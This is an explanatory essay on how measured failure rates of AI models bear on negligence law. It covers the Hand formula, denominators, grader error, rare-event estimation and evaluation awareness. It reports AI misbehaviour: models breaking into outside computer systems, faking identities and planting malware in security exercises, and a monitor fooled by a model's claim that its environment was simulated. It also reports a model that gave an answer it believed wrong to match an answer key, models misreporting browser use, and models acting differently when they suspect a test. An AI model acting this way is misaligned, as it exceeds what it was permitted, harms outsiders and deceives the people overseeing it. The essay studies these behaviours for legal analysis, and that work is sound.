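# How often AI models fail, and what those rates prove in a negligence case

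## What negligence asks about probability, and the four failures in question

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Whether someone was careless depends partly on how likely the harm was, and courts have usually had to judge that likelihood without figures. Developers and outside researchers now produce figures for AI models that write text, answer questions and carry out tasks for users. They count how often a model invents a fact, flatters a user, cheats at a task or misleads people about what it did. But two counts of what looks like the same failure can differ enormously.

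In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two very different failure rates from its investigation of four incidents. In each incident, its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. When Anthropic re-enacted the most worrying incident in a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad, a rate of fewer than one incident per 100 million records.

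In a lawsuit over such a break-in, the plaintiff's lawyer would cite the first number and the company's lawyer would cite the second. A court should probably use neither as it stands, but explaining why requires some law and a few definitions.

### What a claimant has to prove

The elements of negligence are duty, breach, causation, remoteness and damage. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, applies them to the people who build AI systems. Duty is seldom in dispute, because modern courts read it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. For causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Remoteness, which American lawyers call proximate cause, excludes liability for consequences too far removed from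 the carelessness. Damage means an actual injury, typically to a person's body or property. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket, but nobody has a negligence claim. Likewise, a model can fail many times without giving anyone a claim if none of the failures causes an injury.

The claimant has to show that their case is more likely true than not. That standard is separate from the probability of the harm, so a court can be almost certain that a defendant carelessly ignored a one-in-a-thousand risk.

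Foreseeability matters at duty, breach and remoteness, but what must be foreseeable differs at each stage. Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) distinguishes a foreseeable claimant, a foreseeable risk and a foreseeable category of harm. At duty, the question is whether the defendant should have had people like the claimant in mind. Choi thinks some courts might find that the developer of a free AI service owes no duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen at release. At breach, the question is whether the defendant should have foreseen the risk and guarded against it.

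Remoteness depends on the kind of harm. The case note *A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness* traces that rule to the Privy Council, a senior British appeal court, in a dispute between Overseas Tankship and Morts Dock. American practice varies. In *Wells v. City of Vancouver*, a court in Washington State excluded foreseeability from causation but used it to set the limits of duty and to judge the defendant's conduct.

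Selbst illustrates remoteness with a borrowed example. A hybrid car, designed to experiment with ways of saving fuel, runs its engine overnight in the garage to charge its battery and kills the household with carbon monoxide. Its makers foresaw crashes but not poisoning. Selbst thought such surprises unrealistic while each AI tool did a single job, but added that knowing a general-purpose system might do anything could widen what counts as foreseeable. The models now on sale are general-purpose, so this aside from 2020 now applies to the ordinary case.

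At duty and remoteness, the court asks whether this sort of person, or this sort of harm, was foreseeable, and the answer is close to yes or no. The size of the chance matters most at breach, because there the court has to decide how much care the risk required.

### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of how much care is enough comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier. Two men working from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it broke loose along with five other barges. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after the barge, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before it broke loose.

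Was the barge's owner partly at fault for his absence? Judge Learned Hand, writing the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), made the answer depend on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury if she did (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

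B < P × L

Suppose an unattended barge in a busy harbour has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking loose on a given day, and does $100,000 of damage when it does. P × L is then $100 a day. The owner was negligent in leaving it unattended if keeping a bargee aboard would have cost $20 a day, but not if it would have cost $300. The burden includes more than money. Hand remarked that the barge must not be the bargee's prison, and that he must go ashore at times.

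Hand put no figures into the formula. The court considered the short January days, the heavy wartime traffic and the barges constantly moving in and out, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. It left open whether anyone had to be there at night. Hand explained that there could be no general rule because the likelihood of a barge breaking loose varies with the place and the time. An average for all barges would not have helped much, and a model's average failure rate across all its uses has the same weakness.

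Hand defined P as the probability that the barge would break away, and counted the resulting harm under L. Later writers usually define P as the probability of harm itself, as Htin does in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The later definition is safer to use for AI models because many false statements hurt nobody. Multiplying a raw failure rate by the loss from a serious injury will therefore overstate the risk, perhaps by a great deal.

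Some courts would not weigh an AI developer's conduct this way. Choi notes that courts judge doctors and lawyers by the established practice of their profession, and suggests that the same standard may suit AI developers while their methods are still changing quickly. Under that standard, a failure rate would matter mainly for comparing the developer's response with what other competent developers do about failures that frequent. Htin grants that some scholars reject the economic approach altogether, but uses the formula because it turns a vague duty into decisions about resources.

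### Whether a risk was known, and how likely it was

Discussions of AI liability often treat these two questions as one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding statement on English law in July 2026. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thought it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system caused while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That exception depends on what the defendant could have anticipated and sets no minimum frequency for the acts. Selbst reasons differently but reaches a similar conclusion, that someone who knows AI will sometimes err may, for legal purposes, have foreseen its errors in general.

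A single well-documented incident can settle whether a risk was known, but it is almost no evidence of likelihood, since one event among an unknown number of opportunities gives no rate. Htin argues that once an incident database contains a particular failure, other developers have a duty to patch against it. This is rather quick, because under the Hand formula they have that duty only if the patch costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Htin replies that developers can often send out software fixes cheaply over the internet, so B is small and even a small P is enough. That reply works for cheap patches, but less well for a fix that makes the model worse at its job.

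Whether the risk was known also depends on how broadly one describes it. Anthropic had reported milder recklessness in its models before the break-ins came to light, but its testing before release gave no warning of anything so severe. The risk was known if it is described as "reckless pursuit of a task", but arguably not if it is described as "attacks on outsiders' computers".

### The four failures

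A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The familiar example is a lawyer who files a court document citing cases that a model made up. The Taskforce also discusses this example, according to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user in a way that sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a user describes chest pains and says they are surely indigestion, and the model agrees.

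*Reward hacking* means meeting the measure of success on a task without doing what was wanted. The name comes from training, where developers reward a model for output that scores well and the model sometimes gets the score in an unintended way. Anthropic reports an example from its own training records in which a model settled on 7 as the correct answer to a problem but gave 6 because the answer key probably had 6.

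*Deceptive behaviour* is output or action that misleads people about what the model did, knows or intends, whether or not the model has intentions in a human sense. An assistant behaves deceptively if it tells its user it has backed up the files when it has not.

Unauthorised behaviour, in which a model does something nobody permitted, is closely related to deception. In one case from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Measurements often combine the two failures. The 82% in the re-enactment covers faking an identity and deceiving a person, but also planting malicious software and breaking into someone else's system.

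The categories overlap. A false report that the files are safe is both a hallucination and a deception, and it is also reward hacking if it earns the model a good score. Anyone comparing two published rates should therefore check whether both counted the same behavior.

### Test rates and deployment rates

An *incidence rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred. The choice of that second number, the *denominator*, can affect the rate more than anything else. In the search of 481 million records, only 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, such as a web address, and a model without internet access cannot break into anything online. An earlier search by Anthropic covered about 141,000 records of security exercises in which the company believed a model could have got online. It found three of the four incidents, which involved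 six separate runs, or about four in every 100,000. The larger search adds one more run and gives a rate nearly 3,000 times lower.

A *test rate* is an incidence rate measured in a test. Many tests are *elicited*, meaning that somebody chose or built the prompts or scenarios to bring out the failure. A *deployment rate* is the incidence rate in real use of a released model. The two can differ as a crash test differs from a road-accident statistic. A crash test measures the damage when a car hits a wall, not how often drivers hit walls.

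The 82% comes from a test in which an automated auditor ran each scenario and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects the figure to be higher than a fixed scenario would give. The company also does not know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in deployment. The search figure is not a deployment rate either. The records Anthropic lists came from deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, evaluations, training and the logs of subordinate agents. Anthropic does not mention customers' conversations.

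Which rate a court should use depends on who did what. If the claim is that a company should not have released a model to the public, the relevant figure is the deployment rate, adjusted for how often the failure injures someone. If a laboratory is about to run the same exercise with the same faulty connection, the 82% is a better guide, despite its flaws, because the dangerous situation has already arisen. In that case it is a rough estimate of a *conditional rate*, the frequency of a failure once a particular triggering situation exists. Hand reasoned similarly that barges pose more danger when a storm threatens.

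### Who needs the number

Developers need to know the probability of failure for each use before release, when they decide whether a stricter filter or another month of testing would cost less than the harm it prevents. According to SCL's account of the Taskforce's statement, companies that build general-purpose models will generally be less exposed to liability when harm comes from downstream uses that were unforeseeable or inadequately tested. A developer that has measured a failure in a particular use will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable in that use.

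Businesses that deploy models cannot so easily shift liability to the developer. A business remains responsible when its chatbot gives out false information, according to *AI liability clarified*, a news report on the same statement. The law firm Burges Salmon gives the example of a National Health Service trust, which cannot escape liability by blaming an outside developer for a defective tool, because it owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate. SCL lists inadequate testing and validation of AI outputs among the ways a professional may be negligent, along with failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. A hospital or law firm therefore needs two failure rates for its own kind of work, the model's and that of its staff working without the model.

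Injured people carry the burden of proof but have the least access to the evidence. Htin observes that the relevant failures may be recorded in a deployer's internal logs or covered by non-disclosure agreements, and wants deployers to report major failures and near-misses to a central database so that someone can work out P. Without such data, a claimant may have only published failure rates to show a court, many from tests designed to make the model fail.

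## Deciding what to count, and what a small sample can show

A published failure rate depends on four choices: what counts as a failure, what to divide the failures by, who or what grades the outputs, and which uses of the model to sample. Changing any of these can greatly change the rate for the same model.

### What counts as a failure

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), tracked twenty kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. One of them, "fabricated facts", appeared in about 322 of every 100,000 responses from the GPT-5.4 model. This category covers only cases where the model presented something as true after indicating in its private reasoning that it was not. A made-up court case that the model showed no sign of doubting would not count. The figure is therefore closer to a rate of deceptive behaviour than to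 a hallucination rate, and the rate of false statements could be much higher.

A measured failure rate also depends on the cut-off for counting a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counted a response as sycophantic if a grading model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for sycophancy and at least 50 for coherence. A stricter threshold would have produced a lower rate from the same responses.

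### The denominator

Suppose 1,000 people use a medical chatbot for a month. They hold 10,000 conversations and receive 50,000 responses containing 200,000 factual claims. Of those claims, 100 are false. Some of the false claims occur together, so they affect 80 responses, 60 conversations and 50 users.

| Denominator | Failures | Occasions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 200,000 | 0.05% |
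| Responses | 80 | 50,000 | 0.16% |
| Conversations | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Users | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

All four rates are correct, and the highest is a hundred times the lowest. The company will want to cite the lowest, one false claim in 2,000, while an injured user will want to cite the highest, one misled customer in 20. The rate per user is closer to what a court needs if the question is whether the company should have expected to mislead some customers. That rate also depends on the period measured, because more users will encounter a false claim in a year than in a month. Converting one of these rates into another requires knowing how the failures cluster.

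A denominator can also include occasions when the failure was impossible, as with Anthropic's 481 million records. Williams and colleagues call it "calculator hacking" when a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. They found about 35 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but those responses include ones in which the model never opened the browser. If it opened the browser in one response in ten, the rate would be about 350 per 100,000 responses that used the browser.

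### The grader

Few organisations can pay people to read hundreds of thousands of responses, so developers usually have another model grade them. The grader can miss real failures or flag good outputs by mistake. When failures are rare, mistaken flags matter far more than missed failures because there are many more good outputs than bad ones.

Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 responses, and a grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses. In 100,000 responses, the grader catches 9 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags about 100 good responses. The reported rate is therefore about 109 per 100,000, nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are real failures.

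According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), when violations are rare, the proportional error is roughly the false-flag rate divided by the true rate. Here that is 0.1% divided by 0.01%, or ten. The paper also reports that false flags in its field were rarely innocent and that experts usually found them borderline. A defendant who dismisses 92% of the flags as false alarms may therefore be overstating the point.

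Real graders can do much worse than the invented one. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, calculates that if 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flagged would actually be bad.

On a test built to make the model fail, grader error usually makes the measured failure rate too low. If the true test rate is 50%, the invented grader reports about 45%, because it misses a tenth of the failures and has fewer good outputs to flag by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that any grader making both kinds of error will overstate rare outcomes and understate common ones. Uncorrected figures therefore tend to understate the gap between a high test rate and a low deployment rate.

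The simplest remedy is for people to check the flagged cases. In the example, they would read 109 responses and confirm 9. Dividing 9 by the 90% catch rate gives the true figure of 10.

People should also check some of the cases that the grader passed. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), human annotators read 600 posts that a model had flagged because an AI agent seemed to be disclosing information about its owner, and they agreed with 463 of the flags (77.2%). They also read 361 unflagged posts and found 6 disclosures that the model had missed. The paper calls the resulting 1.7% a false negative rate, which is misleading because it is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. The share of disclosures that the model missed could be far larger. If there were 100 unflagged posts for every flagged one, the model would have missed more disclosures than it caught.

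Randomly checking unflagged outputs is impractical when failures are very rare. In the worked example, someone would have to read almost 100,000 unflagged responses to find the one missed failure. It is more practical to run the grader on a collection of known failures and see how many it catches, although known failures may be easier to spot than undiscovered ones.

The other remedy is arithmetic. If *f* is the share of good outputs that the grader wrongly flags and *s* is the share of failures it catches, then

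true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Lee and colleagues recommend this formula, which they take from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. They estimate *f* and *s* from outputs that people have also labelled, and their confidence interval allows for error in both the labelled set and the main sample. For fairly common outcomes, this doesn't require much labelling. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a rather poor grader, about 200 labelled outputs were enough for an interval ten percentage points wide.

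At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a small error in *f* makes the formula's result badly wrong. If the labelled set put *f* at 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 21 per 100,000 instead of 10. If it put *f* at 0.11%, the corrected rate would be below zero. Estimating *f* to within 0.01 percentage points would take nearly 400,000 labelled good outputs, so reading the flagged cases is much less work.

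The labelled outputs should also come from the model being evaluated. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' accuracy on exam questions, including a set on biology. The graders were much worse at marking one model's biology answers than the other's. Applying the same correction for grader error to both models could then make the less accurate one come out ahead with apparent confidence. A developer that validated its grader on last year's model should therefore check it again on this year's.

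No formula helps if the grader is especially likely to miss the worst cases. After the break-ins described earlier, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the most worrying incident because they accepted the model's written claim that its environment was simulated.

Outside researchers usually cannot see that reasoning. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how much this matters by hiding the reasoning from their grader. The average error in their predicted rates of misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for one failure, in which a model conceals its uncertainty.

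### Which use was sampled

The ChatGPT figures above come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), and traffic through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. A hospital that sends patients' files to the model through the API would be relying on a rate measured on quite different use.

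Older data brings a similar problem. Sheahan and Carroll estimated current failure rates using public conversations from 2023 and 2024, about two-thirds of which contained at most two user messages. Their estimates were fairly good for ordinary chat. For the six failures most closely connected with long tasks and tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

A sample can also leave out cases by accident. Anthropic missed the fourth break-in in its earlier search because it overlooked a set of records in which the model had internet access.

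### What it means to find nothing

If a failure has probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Sheahan and Carroll note that, by the same arithmetic, a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

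When 1,000 trials find no failures, 0.3% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A claimant who says the rate is 0.3% misuses the figure, as does a company that says the rate is zero.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the use in question and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the bound rises to about 3.3/*n*. Repeated prompts are a more serious problem. If a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, the 10,000 runs provide a lot of information about those prompts, but little more than 100 runs would about untested ones. In one of the Anthropic incidents, four runs of the same exercise all attacked the same target, so they were hardly independent events.

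An auditor may not recognise a new kind of failure the first time it appears, so detecting one takes more than one sighting. Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold for their sample of about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would certainly notice any new failure that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which left 0.5% for each kind. A failure expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so their threshold was 20 in 700,000, or about 0.003%. The rule of three would have given about 0.0004%, but only for a failure that someone was already looking for and would recognise on sight.

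There is little evidence that a misbehaviour is certain to be discovered if it appears ten times. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT that Williams and colleagues knew of from the period. Their audit would have caught it before release, but it was relatively common.

Much rarer failures will usually escape such a sample. For one that happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of appearing in a sample of one million is

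1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

The test would miss this failure about nine times out of ten, even though the failure would happen every day on a service that handles tens of millions of conversations a day.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Researchers have two main ways to estimate rates below this limit. One relies on the fact that a model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a prompt that gets a safe answer today may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those small chances to predict what a much larger set of prompts would bring out:

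1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts, and estimate for each the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the failure.
2. Rank the prompts. The worst one shows roughly what to expect from the worst prompt in any 1,000, and the tenth worst shows roughly what to expect from the worst in any 100.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.
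4. Fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to 100,000 prompts.

The researchers tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that any single prompt would succeed in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

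A court will probably care more about the chance of at least one failure across all use than about the worst prompt. Jones and colleagues also forecast that chance, but their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, even when they started from 1,000 prompts. Such a forecast could help a developer decide where to look for problems, but it would be a weak basis for a precise P in the Hand formula.

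Only ten points determine the line, so an unlucky sample can make the forecast inaccurate. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the probability of harmful answers in general. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and they assumed that prompts in deployment would be the same kind as the test prompts. That assumption fails if users change their approach when a model refuses.

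### Making failures common, then correcting for it

The other approach, *importance sampling*, makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it once in 10. In 500 tries, the altered version produces about 50 harmful answers. The altered version was 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each one, so each counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty thousandths divided by 500 tries is 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's rate. In practice the answers differ, so each is weighted by its own probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

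Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, altered the inputs instead of the model. They used very small language models and artificial inputs, such as random strings of Spanish words or computer code. A "failure" meant that the model produced one chosen token (a word or piece of a word). They first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true rates, and picked tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once by chance.

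Importance sampling searched for inputs that would produce the token and then reweighted them. Wu and Hilton compared this with *activation extrapolation*, which needs no examples of the failure. Their main version records the model's internal state for many ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. That turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the token. Both methods did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

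That ranking now looks less secure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same small models. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events because the search never found an input that produced them. The main activation method avoided zeros but overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton had used the true rates to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them, but nobody would have those rates in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. If an expert witness reports a rate of zero from importance sampling, the search may simply have failed to find an input that produces the event.

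Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to failures closer to those that matter in court. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. With 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they shifted the model's internal activity in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this altered version and reweighted them. The results generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to measure a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy on two of the models, though with only 20 leading questions for each.

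Those checks do not cover the lowest estimates. If 10,000 ordinary samples of a request contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left such requests out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are far below that rate. For one request for ways to demean someone because of their gender, they put the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model at about 5 in a trillion. The worst of 25 rewordings of that request raised the chance to 1.5 in 1,000. A rate for a single wording is a poor guide to what users will get when they ask the same thing in their own words.

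The method also has practical limits. It requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so a claimant suing over a closed model would need the developer's cooperation or a court order. It also depends on a grading model, with all the problems described above. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. The method remains untested on long conversations and tasks involving tools, where some of the worst failures occur.

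### What to ask of a rate offered in evidence

- What exactly counted as a failure, and where was the cut-off?
- What is the denominator, and could the failure have happened on every occasion it includes?
- How often does the grader flag good outputs and miss bad ones, and did anyone measure this on the model in question?
- How many of the flagged cases did a person confirm?
- Which product, users and period did the sample come from, and how closely does the use in dispute resemble them?
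- How many independent trials were there, and if none failed, what is 3/*n*?
- If the rate is too low for the sample to show directly, how did the researchers estimate it, and has anyone checked the method at rates that low?

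## Estimating a deployment rate from tests

When a developer decides whether to release a model, it has test rates for the new model and deployment rates for the old one. The new model's deployment rate, which would be the most useful figure to a court, does not exist yet. If someone later sues over the release, the court will decide breach by asking what a reasonable developer would have expected from the figures it had. That depends on how well anyone can predict a deployment rate from tests.

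### Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that drew bad responses from earlier models. Williams and colleagues give GPT-5.4's failure rates on these prompts alongside its production rates in ChatGPT, for nine kinds of content that OpenAI forbids. A turn is one reply from the model. The last column divides the test rate by the production rate.

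| Forbidden content | Rate on difficult prompts | Rate per 100,000 ChatGPT turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | about 280 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 15.9 | about 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
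| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts the second column into the third. An expert who applied the harassment ratio to graphic violence would predict about 51 failures per 100,000 turns, nearly four times the real figure. The same ratio applied to sexual content would give about 20, less than a fifth of the real figure.

The ratio changes from model to model, so using a separate one for each kind of content doesn't solve the problem. For hate, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 150 for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues fitted a curve for each category to the three older models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rates. The prediction was close for graphic violence (12.1 against 13.7), but it was half the real rate for sexual content and one-sixteenth of the real rate for non-violent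 crime.

Test and deployment failure rates sometimes move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content on difficult prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in ChatGPT rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. A company could truthfully tell a court that its new model had improved on the test, even though users encountered the failure more often.

### Why the rates diverge

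The main reason is how the test messages were selected. Suppose a model produced harassment only in response to messages like those in the test. A ratio of 330 would then mean that about one turn in 330 involved such a message. The same assumption gives one in 60 for sexual content and one in 1,200 for graphic violence. The ratio therefore depends heavily on what users ask for, and a different group of users can change it even if the model stays the same.

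OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, warns that error rates on difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". The 21% is therefore more useful as a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT produces harassment when the user has already steered the conversation towards abuse. A claimant who cites it as the overall chance that ChatGPT will produce harassment ignores that warning.

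Selection also distorts comparisons between models. The card describes a set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help) that OpenAI generated by attacking its earlier models, so those models score badly on it. A new model with different weaknesses could score much better without being safer overall, because nobody has yet collected the prompts that work on it.

Narrow coverage, by contrast, makes a test underestimate the deployment rate. On the extremism prompts, four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0%. Over the same releases, the rate in ChatGPT was 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000 turns. Users were evidently finding prompts that caused failures but were not in the test.

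The test and the product may also differ in their safeguards. OpenAI runs its difficult-prompt tests on the model alone, without the product's filters and other protections. That is sensible for finding faults in the model, but it makes the test rate a worse guide to how often failures reach users.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for, because it can change the model's behaviour on the same task. Williams and colleagues measured it by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified mostly came from people trying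 out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Those figures show that GPT-5.2 could tell a test from real use when asked, but not whether it thinks about this unasked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the first *prompted* and the second *unprompted* evaluation awareness. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly working against its developers or users), in 1.2% of runs on tests for reward hacking, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

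Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the institute's results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% against 11.0%), but when asked afterwards, it identified tests far more often (45.5% against 12.5%).

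The usual worry is that a model behaves well in tests because it is being watched, which makes the measured failure rate too low. The measured rate can also be too high. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, examined how agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models handled these worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a correct explanation had the opposite effect to a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often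 guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

A party who wants a court to adjust a test rate for evaluation awareness needs evidence about that particular test, including whether the awareness raised or lowered the rate. Without that evidence, a low rate may prove very little. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. According to the system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

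A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always make the estimate less reliable. The British case study notes that if the task itself makes a model suspect a test, the model will also be suspicious when people set the same task in real use. Its behaviour in the test is then still a reasonable guide. The estimate becomes less reliable when the suspicion comes from clues that exist only in the test, such as an artificial file system.

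### Deployment simulation

The most direct way round these problems is to test the new model on what users actually ask. Williams and colleagues call their version *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
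4. Have a grading model check every reply against fixed definitions. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose a tenant asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a deposit. The simulation might keep all three questions and the first two answers, but replace the third answer with a new one from GPT-5.4. The tenant never sees the new answer, so a failure in it cannot hurt them. The method does not simulate the tenant's reaction to the new answer, but early experiments with longer simulations brought no meaningful improvement.

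Because the simulated conversations open with messages from real users, they mostly avoid the selection problem and lack most of the clues that would reveal a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real traffic.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and forms of deception.

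The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a rate will rise or fall. Among the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with difficult prompts, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is about as good as chance. The advantage shrinks when smaller changes are included, with deployment simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and difficult prompts in 16.

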